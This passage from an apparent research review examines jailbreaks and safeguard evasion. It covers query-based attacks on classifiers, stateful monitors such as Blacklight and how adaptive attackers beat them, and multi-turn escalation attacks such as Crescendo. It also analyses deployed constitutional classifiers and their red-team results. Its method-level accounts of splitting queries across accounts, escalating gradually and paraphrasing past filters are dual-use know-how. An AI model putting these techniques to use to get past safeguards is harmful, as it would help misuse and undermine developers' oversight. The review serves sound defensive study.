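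The researchers also tried to evade their own monitor by disguising each query. In the most successful version, a network altered every picture as much as it could without changing the picture's label. This attack succeeded 76 percent of the time and set off 97 alarms per success. When the monitor compared raw pixels instead of the encoder's summaries, the same attack set off only 12 alarms per success.

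This advantage comes from an invariance requirement on the encoder itself. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained it to give similar summaries to a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened versions, and different summaries to unrelated pictures. Over-invariance is less dangerous in a monitor than in a filter, because an encoder that gives similar summaries to two unrelated pictures causes a false alarm rather than a wrong acceptance.

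An attacker with many accounts can spread queries among them, so Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared each query with those of all users. Comparing whole pictures would take too long, so Blacklight uses short fingerprints:

1. It rounds the colour values, which removes very small changes.
2. It takes every run of 20 consecutive values and converts each run into a code with a one-way function, which an attacker cannot reverse.
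3. It keeps 50 of the codes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It rejects a query that shares too many codes with an earlier one.

A small colour photograph has 3,072 values and 3,053 such runs. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, less than 1 percent of the total, so the fingerprint usually barely changes. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. Attackers who kept sending queries after the first rejection never succeeded.

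That result did not hold against attackers who adapt to the monitor. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested such attackers on Blacklight and three other systems, one of which classifies malware. For every combination of system and dataset, at least one attack succeeded 99 percent of the time or more. Attackers who saw only verdicts did less well in the hardest tests. Against Blacklight on large photographs, four such attacks succeeded between 38 and 93 percent of the time, and the best used about 1,000 queries. Making Blacklight more sensitive to similarity forced attackers to use more queries but did not stop them.

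Faster attacks also weakened the 2019 monitor without any disguise, because the monitor relies on attacks needing long searches. One attack that accepts any wrong label needed an average of 146 queries and three accounts, while the original experiments had suggested hundreds of accounts.

Later designs look at more than pairs of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that comparing one query with one earlier query can cause false alarms for ordinary users and gives adaptive attackers a fixed threshold to avoid. It proposes analysing the history of queries as a whole. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) groups similar queries and then examines how the classifier's outputs change over time within each group. It reports high accuracy even against the adaptive method that defeated Blacklight. This result is encouraging, but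 Blacklight also withstood every countermeasure that Li and colleagues tried, and others later devised one that defeated it.

### Language is harder to search and harder to monitor

An attacker can blend two photographs in any proportion but generally cannot do the same with two sentences. Nothing lies 30 percent of the way from "explain" to "solve", for example. The earlier calculation that ten queries can find the boundary in a chain of 1,000 requests applies only if someone has already written the chain.

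Estimating a direction in text is harder still, because it takes many changes too small to matter individually, and the smallest edit to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Coarse steps slow the search even in images, and swapping a word is a far coarser step than changing a colour value by one. Commercial filters accept only whole-number colour values, and Debenedetti and colleagues think this is probably why the commercial filter was much harder to evade than the research models.

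Verdict-only attacks can work on discrete inputs. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, attacked classifiers of tabular data, such as credit card records, in which some entries are categories with no natural midpoint. Their method ranks categories by their estimated influence on the prediction and uses that order to search. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, including against language models adapted to read tables. But estimating influence normally takes many evaluations of the model, which their formula for the number of queries leaves out. The search is also more limited in a table, which has fixed columns and a list of valid entries for each, than in a request, which can be rewritten in countless ways.

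Results on text are also harder to interpret because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. For an attack on pictures, researchers can report success at a change of 8 out of 255, and another team can repeat the test at the same limit. For text, the number of changed words, the similarity of two vectors and a human judgement of meaning can give different answers. An edit may also get a request accepted by removing what made it harmful. If a guard refuses "Solve the equation in exercise 4" and accepts "Solve the equation in exercise for", the attacker gains something only if the assistant still understands the request. Counting accepted texts therefore overstates an attack's success unless someone checks whether each text still makes the original request.

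Feedback nevertheless helps attackers who work with text. Xin and colleagues' automated attack got past a moderation service far more often once it could use the service's verdicts, but the study did not compare filters that differ in consistency. Han and colleagues came closer to that comparison, using chatbots. Their adaptive attacker, which also saw replies and harm scores, almost always succeeded before consistency training and almost never after the more effective training method. Any help the attacker got from steadier verdicts was much smaller than the protection gained. The test covered disguised versions of plainly harmful requests, not requests close to the policy line.

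Monitoring for similarity also transfers poorly from images to text. Li and colleagues borrowed the idea of fingerprints from plagiarism and spam detectors, but left applying Blacklight to language for future work. Fingerprints of exact word sequences would miss a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. An encoder trained on paraphrases could recognise it, but ordinary users also send similar requests in a row. For example, a pupil might ask about exercise 4, rephrase the question after an unclear answer, and then ask about exercise 5. These requests would show the same pattern of similarity as an attacker's. The 0.1 percent false alarm rate in the 2019 experiment came from unrelated pictures in random order, so it can't be used to estimate how often a text monitor would flag that pupil.

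## Experiments on conversations that escalate gradually

A chatbot processes the whole conversation before each reply, so earlier messages can change how it treats the next one. Multi-turn attacks depend on this. One explanation for their success, the boundary-walking account, is that the chatbot accepts each message because it closely resembles one it has already accepted. For example, a pupil might ask a homework assistant a general question about method, move in small steps, and end with "Solve the equation in exercise 4", which the assistant would have refused if it had come first.

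If the account is correct, experiments should show that the same final request succeeds more often after a conversation than alone. Small, even steps should work better than a sudden jump to the same end point, and steps in rising order should work better than the same steps shuffled. A model trained to treat similar requests alike should also be easier to lead across the boundary than one without that training.

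Four other explanations compete with it:

- More attempts. A long conversation gives the pupil more chances to ask, and one of them may succeed by luck.
- Divided intent. The pupil asks for each line of the working separately. The policy forbids none of these requests, and the pupil puts the answer together.
- Adaptation. The pupil reads each reply and adjusts the next question to it.
- Continuation. The assistant has already written half of the solution and tends to finish it, because language models continue the text in front of them.

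All of these can operate in one conversation, so a high success rate doesn't reveal which of them was responsible.

Gradual escalation usually begins with questions that the policy clearly allows. Later messages refer back to the chatbot's replies and ask for a little more each time. An attacker who is refused can go back a step and try a different message. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described an early automated version, Crescendo, in 2024, and researchers still use it as a standard comparison. In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found 45 multi-turn methods in the literature up to August 2026.

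### Budgets and judges

Published success rates for these methods mostly can't be compared. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five of the attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. At first, each attack had its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target, and its original judge, a language model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues then counted a success only if three judges agreed. Finally, they also cut the budget to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per message and no fresh starts. GPT-5 gave these results:

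| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 21% | 11% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71% | 12% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 38% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 26% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 19% | 18% |

The attack that ranked lowest in the first column ranked second in the last column. Foot-In-The-Door, named after the psychologists' term for opening with a small request, dropped 59 points solely because the judges changed. Requiring three judges to agree may overcorrect, since one strict judge can reject an attack that actually succeeded.

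Individual judges can be badly wrong. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked two of them against human ratings. Llama Guard called 60 percent of the harmless replies from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model harmful. A GPT-based judge agreed with people only 13 percent of the time on the DeepSeek model's replies, but 91 percent of the time on replies from GPT-4.1-mini. A measured difference between two chatbots may therefore come from the judge. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety and declined to pool results across such different protocols. Comparisons within one experiment, where the judge and budget stay fixed, are more informative.

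### Asking again and building up

Li and colleagues compared three ways of making the same harmful requests: asking once, repeating the request with minor rewording after each refusal, and escalating gradually from safe, related subjects. The repeated and gradual versions took about the same number of messages.

| Model | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Escalated gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
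| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition raised the success rate by at most 6 percentage points, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62. This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that multi-turn attacks are just repeated attempts, because all the repeats took place inside one conversation. If every request to GPT-4o had an independent 12 percent chance of success, at least one of just two tries would succeed 23 percent of the time, more than the 18 percent that repeated asking achieved. Either success depended mostly on which request was made, or earlier refusals in the conversation made further refusals more likely. A fairer baseline for gradual escalation would start a new conversation after each refusal.

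The size of the gap also depends on the judge. The gradual method in this experiment was modelled on Foot-In-The-Door, whose success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87 to 18 percent when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. If gradual conversations tend to end in milder replies that a lenient judge still counts as harmful, a stricter judge would narrow the gap.

*MultiBreak* provides some evidence that restarting a conversation helps an attacker a good deal, even when the attacker changes nothing. Song and colleagues ran each of its 10,389 scripted conversations, which have two to six user messages each, up to ten times from the beginning. With Llama Guard as the judge, 68 percent of the scripts succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on the first run and 94 percent within ten runs. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 75 and 88 percent.

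Some of that increase may be judging error, because ten runs also give the judge ten chances to mislabel a harmless reply. Song and colleagues repeated the test on a subsample at temperature 0, where a model should nearly always give the same answer to the same text. Success against Llama 3.1 8B still rose from 59 percent on the first run to 90 percent within ten runs, so the chatbot's own randomness probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

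The methods differ more clearly when *MT-JailBench* cuts their budgets. With each attack's own judge, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming lost between 12 and 36 points across the four models tested. Foot-In-The-Door lost at most 8 points, and Crescendo changed by no more than about 5 in either direction. Extra attempts therefore explain part of the success of some multi-turn attacks, but Crescendo gains little from going beyond ten exchanges.

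### Small steps and sudden jumps

A second experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing boundary-walking directly. They asked seven open models a series of auxiliary questions, which an existing dataset had graded by malice, and then a final harmful question. In one version, the malice rose with each question. In another, all the auxiliary questions had low malice, so the conversation jumped from mild questions to the harmful one. The last version mixed the levels in no particular order.

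| Model | Rising malice | Low malice, then a jump | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Average | 89% | 77% | 60% |

Conversations with rising malice always succeeded at least as often as the alternatives, as boundary-walking predicts. But the middle column is harder for that account to explain, because its conversations have no intermediate steps and still succeeded 77 percent of the time on average. For every model except Mistral, the gains that Li and colleagues report are nearly as large as the final success rates, which suggests that few of the harmful questions would have succeeded without a lead-in. On the Vicuna models and Qwen2, a mild preamble worked almost as well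 as gradual escalation. The intermediate steps added much only on Llama-3 and Gemma, where they raised the success rate by 36 and 24 percentage points.

The mixed conversations are harder to interpret because some of them must have opened with a very malicious question, and an early refusal could have lowered the success rate as much as the loss of order did.

Li and colleagues also kept the total rise in malice fixed and varied how they divided it among four steps. Three of their seven schedules are enough to show the pattern:

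| Rise at each step | Llama-3 | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 68% | 72% | 100% | 90% |
| 1, 0, 1, 2 | 96% | 80% | 28% | 84% |
| 1, 1, 0, 2 | 88% | 74% | 10% | 79% |

The schedule in the first row has the best average of all seven. It beats the other two in the table by a large margin on Qwen2 but loses to both on Llama-3. If small steps were what mattered, it should win on every model. Li and colleagues suggest that keeping the early messages mild avoids triggering the model's defences too soon.

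The results are also noisy. Every rate is a multiple of 2 percent, as it would be with 50 questions per model. The even schedule appears to be the same in both experiments, but from the earlier experiment to this one its success rate fell from 82 to 68 percent on Llama-3 and rose from 74 to 96 percent on ChatGLM. Differences of 10 or 15 points in either table could easily be chance. The questions are also graded by malice rather than similarity, so two questions one grade apart may have little wording in common.

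Song and colleagues measured similarity as the average cosine similarity between each message and the reply next to it. In conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, it was 0.60 for *MultiBreak*, 0.53 for an attack called ActorAttack and 0.36 for RedQueen, a collection built from templates. Their first-run success rates, as judged by Llama Guard, followed the same order, at 71, 38 and 6 percent. That fits the boundary-walking account, but three collections that differ in many other ways are weak evidence. RedQueen's success rate was also much higher under the GPT-based judge, at 58 percent.

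A more basic doubt is that training a model to treat paraphrases alike gives it no obvious reason to treat the successive messages of these conversations alike. SAFER, the robustness training that made text classifiers less sensitive to antonyms, treated two words as interchangeable only if their similarity was at least 0.8. Song and colleagues' figure of 0.6 isn't directly comparable, because it is based on sentence vectors rather than word vectors, and it compares messages with replies rather than with earlier messages. But 0.6 is still a long way from the similarity expected of a paraphrase.

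### Scripts, replies and divided goals

*MultiBreak* uses scripts, which can't react to what the chatbot says, so it also tests whether attackers need to adapt. They evidently don't, since the scripts succeeded between 68 and 83 percent of the time on five models on the first run, as scored by Llama Guard.

But these scripts had been selected because they worked. Song and colleagues generated candidates with language models trained for the purpose, tried them on several open models, and kept those with a success rate of at least 75 percent across combinations of model and judge. The attacker's trial and error therefore took place before the test. When Song and colleagues used the same generators to write conversations for 50 new requests, with no such selection reported, the success rates were much lower. Averaged over three open models, the plain requests succeeded 10 percent of the time,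 conversations of two to six messages 17 percent, and conversations of seven to ten messages 16 percent.

The paper's more striking comparison between single messages and conversations is less reliable. It reports gains of up to 45 points for six-message conversations over single-message attacks in the same category of harm. However, the single-message attacks came from a different tool, and the figure covers only the five categories in which those attacks did worst. Categories chosen for their low scores on one test are likely to score higher on another, even if the two kinds of attack are equally effective.

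Zhang and colleagues found more support for adaptation. Starting from Crescendo, they swapped in parts of the other attacks one at a time. Replacing the component that writes the messages reduced success substantially, while changing how the attack handles refusals and when it restarts had moderate effects. The two strongest attacks in their controlled comparison, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the previous reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. The message-writing components also differ in other ways, so the cleanest test would run the same component with and without access to the replies.

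Broomfield and colleagues found a small average gain from spreading an instruction over several messages, which gives little support to the idea that dividing the intent is enough to make multi-turn attacks strong. Li and colleagues also describe, but did not test, attacks that divide a goal among separate conversations and combine the answers afterwards. Where such attacks work, boundary-walking can't be the reason, because none of the conversations contains a path from an allowed request to a forbidden one.

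### Consistency with earlier answers

A chatbot can be consistent across conversations, giving the same answer to two wordings of one request, or within a conversation, helping with the next request because it helped with the last. Consistency training targets the first. A model could be perfectly consistent in that sense and still judge each new request in a conversation on its merits.

To isolate the second kind, an experimenter would keep the final request and all the information in the conversation the same and vary only whether the chatbot itself had agreed earlier. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, came close to this. It tested Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts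 to produce harmful content. In earlier work, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to an average of 3.8 percent. Automated Crescendo, limited to ten messages and ten steps back, succeeded 64 percent of the time on the ordinary model and 54 percent on the hardened one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then examined five successful conversations. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a piece of a reply came from a harmful or a harmless exchange. The probe was right on more than 99 percent of held-out examples from single exchanges. They gave the model the final harmful reply with only the last request before it, then with the last two exchanges, and so on up to the whole conversation. The words of the reply never changed, so any difference in the probe's classification had to come from the history.

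As more conversation history was added, the probe classified less of the reply as harmful. The steepest drop usually came with the first added exchange. A long series of small steps would more naturally produce a gradual decline, so this looks more like the effect of a change of context than of small steps accumulating.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two further tests on the role of the model's earlier replies. In the first, they removed the markers that show which parts of the conversation the model wrote, so that the entire history arrived as a single message from the user. The probe's verdicts were almost identical, and the model still generally gave a harmful answer. The model evidently did not need to recognise the earlier replies as its own, which counts against any explanation based on commitment. In the second test, they kept the history but prevented the model from using the content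 of its earlier replies. In some conversations the probe then classified more of the final reply as harmful, and in others the change made little difference. This suggests that the content of the earlier replies can matter, regardless of who wrote them.

The evidence is limited to five conversations with one family of small models. All five attacks succeeded, so the results can't show whether the models' internal states differ when an attack fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may respond to something other than harmfulness. It was trained only on single exchanges, and they did not compare the results with harmless conversations of the same length.

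Models continue text that seems to be their own. The prefill attacks that Gautam and colleagues studied exploit this by writing the opening words of the model's reply. In their experiments, consistency training on outputs eliminated the extra compliance that these attacks caused. Training for the first kind of consistency therefore reduced a weakness related to the second. If both kinds were a single tendency, one would expect the training to make that weakness worse.

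### Defences that read the whole conversation

If history makes the difference, a defence should read it. Some deployed classifiers already judge whole exchanges, and researchers have tested several experimental systems.

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that needs no training. A language model rates the risk of the current message, R, from 1 to 5. A second check looks for signs of an attack in the conversation, and a third checks whether the chatbot's replies could help one. If either the second or third check raised an alarm at the previous message, the system increases the score by an amount proportional to 1 − (R − 1)/4. An alarm counts in full when the current message looks harmless (R = 1), half as much when R = 3, and not at all when R = 5, because the message is then clearly harmful by itself. The system adds another penalty if the score has not fallen over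 three consecutive messages. It refuses when the score exceeds 3.5, and then refuses every later message in that conversation.

The table compares THRD with two single-message defences, PROACT and SAGE, which Ma and colleagues applied to each message separately. The attack is X-Teaming.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 100% | 10% |
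| | PROACT | 64% | 20% |
| | SAGE | 86% | 61% |
| | THRD | 4% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 87% | 16% |
| | PROACT | 47% | 17% |
| | SAGE | 18% | 100% |
| | THRD | 2% | 19% |

These results are excellent, but nobody had designed the attacks to defeat THRD, although they did adapt to the chatbot's replies. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, which consists of single messages, so the test never exercised the parts of the system that depend on earlier messages. An ordinary conversation on a sensitive subject could trigger the history check or the penalty, which applies even when the score stays level. One false alarm would end the conversation permanently, and the over-refusal figures don't measure how often that would happen. The checks also took 15 to 22 seconds per message on the researchers' hardware.

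In other tests by Ma and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, rating only the current message cut the attack success rate from 87 to 33 percent, so many of the messages were suspicious on their own. The two history-based checks brought the rate down to 2 percent. THRD first refused at the second message or earlier in 74 percent of the attacks it caught on Qwen and 91 percent on Llama, so these conversations were not very gradual. In a test with a different attack, shuffling the history before the check raised the success rate from 0.7 to 1.3 percent on one model and from 0.8 to 1.2 percent on the other. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that order matters, but the effect is tiny and suggests that the check relies mostly on what the conversation contains.

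Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) report very different results in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, for which they adapted GradSafe, one of the filters Xin and colleagues compared. GradSafe pairs a prompt with an agreeing reply ("Sure") and calculates the gradient, the direction in which training on that pair would change the model's weights. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and that of a typical harmful prompt. Sheta and colleagues scored each user message, each run of several messages, or all the user messages together, and used the highest score for the conversation.

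Performance was measured as the chance that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. With runs of three messages, the detector reached 0.98 when the harmless conversations were 183 synthetic ones, but only 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations between users and chatbots. The threshold that flagged 9 percent of the harmless synthetic conversations flagged 91 percent of the real ones. THRD's 12 and 19 percent come from similarly tidy test material.

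More history made the detector worse:

| Attacks, compared with real harmless conversations | Single messages | Runs of three | All messages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 537 written by people | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 149 successful runs of Crescendo | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the few harmful ones. That may be true of Llama 3.1 8B, which produced these figures. But on Qwen2.5 7B, every setting scored between 0.55 and 0.59, and reading all the messages together worked best.

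The Crescendo row is the most informative. Its score, well below 0.5, means that the attackers' messages looked less harmful to the detector than those of ordinary users. By this measure, the attackers did not escalate towards forbidden requests. The detector reads only the user's messages, and in these attacks the harmful material appeared in the chatbot's replies. A monitor that ignores replies would miss such an attack no matter how far back it reads.

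NBF-LLM, a defence that Hu, Robey and Liu proposed in 2025, uses a barrier function, a tool from control theory that defines a set of safe states and rules out any step that would leave it. In NBF-LLM, the state is the condition of the dialogue. In tests by Song and colleagues, the defence cut the first-run success of *MultiBreak* scripts from 71 to 19 percent on GPT-4.1-mini and from 62 to 24 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. They did not report how many harmless conversations it blocked, so the improvement could partly come from refusing more requests of every kind.

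### How much boundary-walking explains

Boundary-walking probably contributes to some multi-turn attacks, but it is not the main reason they work. The best evidence for it is that gradual escalation beat a sudden jump on Llama-3 and Gemma, and that evenly sized steps did best on average. The evidence against it is that a mild preamble followed by a jump was usually enough, that one earlier exchange produced most of the internal change in the Microsoft study, and that the most effective gradual attack under controlled conditions used messages that a detector rated as more innocent than normal conversation. Context that makes a request look legitimate explains all of these results, and so does the attacker's freedom to search for a conversation that works, before or during the attack.

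The link to invariance requirements is even weaker, because none of these experiments compares the same model before and after training to treat similar requests alike. An experimenter could easily do this by taking fixed scripts that escalate in small steps, sending each final request both alone and at the end of its script, and repeating the test after consistency training. If invariance helps attackers cross the boundary in small steps, the gap between the two success rates should widen after training. Han and colleagues' adaptive attacker did much worse after consistency training, but it was disguising plainly harmful requests, and a defence against disguise could leave that gap unchanged or even widen it.

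## Evidence from deployed safeguards

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed papers on guard models that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training they describe includes an invariance requirement and some precautions against its side effects.

### One policy, many wordings

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which uses two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores the reply as the model writes it and stops the reply once the score passes a threshold. Both learn from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The constitution for chemical weapons classes acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

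The constitution becomes training data in three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the constitution's categories, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Automated transformations paraphrase these examples, translate them or wrap them in known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.

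The transformations should preserve meaning, so a reworded example can keep its label. Pinneri and Louizos's method also requires a guard to treat rewordings alike, but its targets came from the guard's own scores. These labels come from a written policy, so training on them doesn't spread the guard's own mistakes from one wording to another. The guard can still learn to ignore a real difference if a transformation changes what a request asks for.

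The harmless half of the constitution reduces that risk. Some of its entries, such as purifying natural gas and developing release systems for a computer program, share words with rules in the harmful half, so a guard that relied on those words would misclassify these examples.

Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks as the number of transformations increased. They held wrong refusals to a fixed limit, so the gain didn't come from refusing more requests indiscriminately.

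But the training data may be thin near the policy line. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to check that the "benign" queries they generate stay away from the classification boundary, because queries close to it make the data noisy. For the eleven graded requests to the homework assistant, this would be like training on requests 0 to 3 and 8 to 10. A guard that follows the policy and refuses everything from request 6 upwards fits those examples, but so does one that refuses only from request 8.

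### What the first red teamers found

Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. No jailbreak they reported got answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

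An improved version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It refused an additional 0.38 percent of 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19, and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. A bug bounty produced one universal jailbreak against this generation of classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

In the most serious reports on the prototype, red teamers often paraphrased a harmful question until it looked innocent. Sharma and colleagues think that many of the resulting answers were much less useful than their scores implied, because the automated grader could not reliably distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions. They also gave a sample of the red teamers' prompts to a model with no safety training and no classifiers. It produced a sufficiently detailed answer only 16 percent of the time, probably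 because many prompts no longer asked the original question. One would expect this result if the boundary follows the policy reasonably well, since the red teamers had to give up some of the original question's meaning to get past the classifiers.

### Reading the reply together with the request

The first design judged the prompt and the reply separately. An attacker could scatter a request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its reply, so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful. These tricks also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a science test from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another lowered it to 32 percent.

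Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt. In their final two-stage system, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

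The probe has to judge unfinished replies, although each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two replies may open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training loss at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

where zₜ is the probe's harm score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all positions. If the scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −2 and 2, the last point gets about 98 percent of the weight. The probe can thus rate the opening as harmless and change its verdict later, at almost no penalty. Each unfinished reply differs from the next by a single token, so this training deliberately allows different verdicts on close neighbours.

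Red teamers attacked four systems. A high-risk finding is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk findings | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
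| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Costs are relative to the first row. In absolute terms, Anthropic puts the final system's extra computing cost at about 1 percent.

The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk findings, and would produce one or none by chance roughly 12 percent of the time. The evidence for reading whole exchanges is stronger. The three systems that do so had eight high-risk findings in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. That comparison is still rough, because the target questions and the bounty changed during testing.

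Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. The table lists 0.073 percent for the older design, which makes the improvement much smaller. The bounty did not reveal everything attackers could do. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Monitoring queries and accounts

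The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. According to Computer Weekly's account of the institute's December 2025 trends report, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes in earlier model generations to several hours.

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search got past two deployed classifiers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, using only feedback on whether each attempt was flagged. The search triggered many flags in the process.

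The classifiers accepted requests that were still harmful, so the failure was over-sensitivity. Stricter invariance would have helped prevent it if the invariance had covered the relevant changes. AISI did not compare classifiers with different degrees of invariance, so the result can't show whether greater invariance made the search easier.

AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop such searches, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. This is promising because the searches trigger flags. Suppose a search triggers 10,000 flags and the developer closes an account after 50. The attacker then needs 200 accounts, and a monitor that pools queries across accounts may notice the search before it finishes. AISI's test accounts were exempt from bans, but it says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. The finding therefore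 applies to the classifiers, not to the whole system around them. Both companies have since built specific countermeasures, but AISI does not say how well these work. Laboratory monitors have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions that some of the company's defences analyse patterns of misuse after the fact. This requires stored traffic. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a 30-day retention window for these models, which Anthropic justifies partly as a way to catch new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests. Stored traffic could matter particularly for over-invariance. Over-invariance raises no flags, so a count of flags would miss it, but a later review with a better classifier might find it.

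### A margin of deliberate refusals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that deliberately block some cybersecurity requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. The margin resembles the "refuse if any" rule, which spreads refusals but not acceptances. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers gets answers to requests in the margin, and those answers are unlikely to do harm.

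The margin soon had a public test when Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was a borderline case involving routine defensive work. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. A retrained classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

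Other tests of the Fable 5 safeguards found few weaknesses. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty, with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak, though two jailbreaks worked on specific, simpler tasks.

Anthropic offers the same model under two names, Fable with strong safeguards and Mythos with fewer, which makes it possible to measure how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test. Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo notes that the tasks did not involve cybersecurity.

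A wide margin also makes flags less useful for finding attackers. At a flag rate of 0.05 percent, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 queries has about a 39 percent chance of getting at least one flag. If the margin raised that rate to 1 percent, the same user would get ten flags on average, and a rule that closed accounts after ten flags would close about half of these ordinary users' accounts.

Anthropic has since narrowed the margin in biology. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost every biology query. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. The system then diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those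 with both legitimate and dangerous uses). The 85 percent figure measures the benefit to users, but Anthropic gives no miss rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the classifier now misses more of these requests.

In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic also chose a wider margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks.

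### Different answers for vetted users

Some requests are hard to classify as safe or harmful because the text doesn't show who is asking. A question about a software flaw may come from the person repairing it or from someone planning to exploit it. Tiered access makes the decision depend on the user as well as the wording. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this approach in the latest release, where anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

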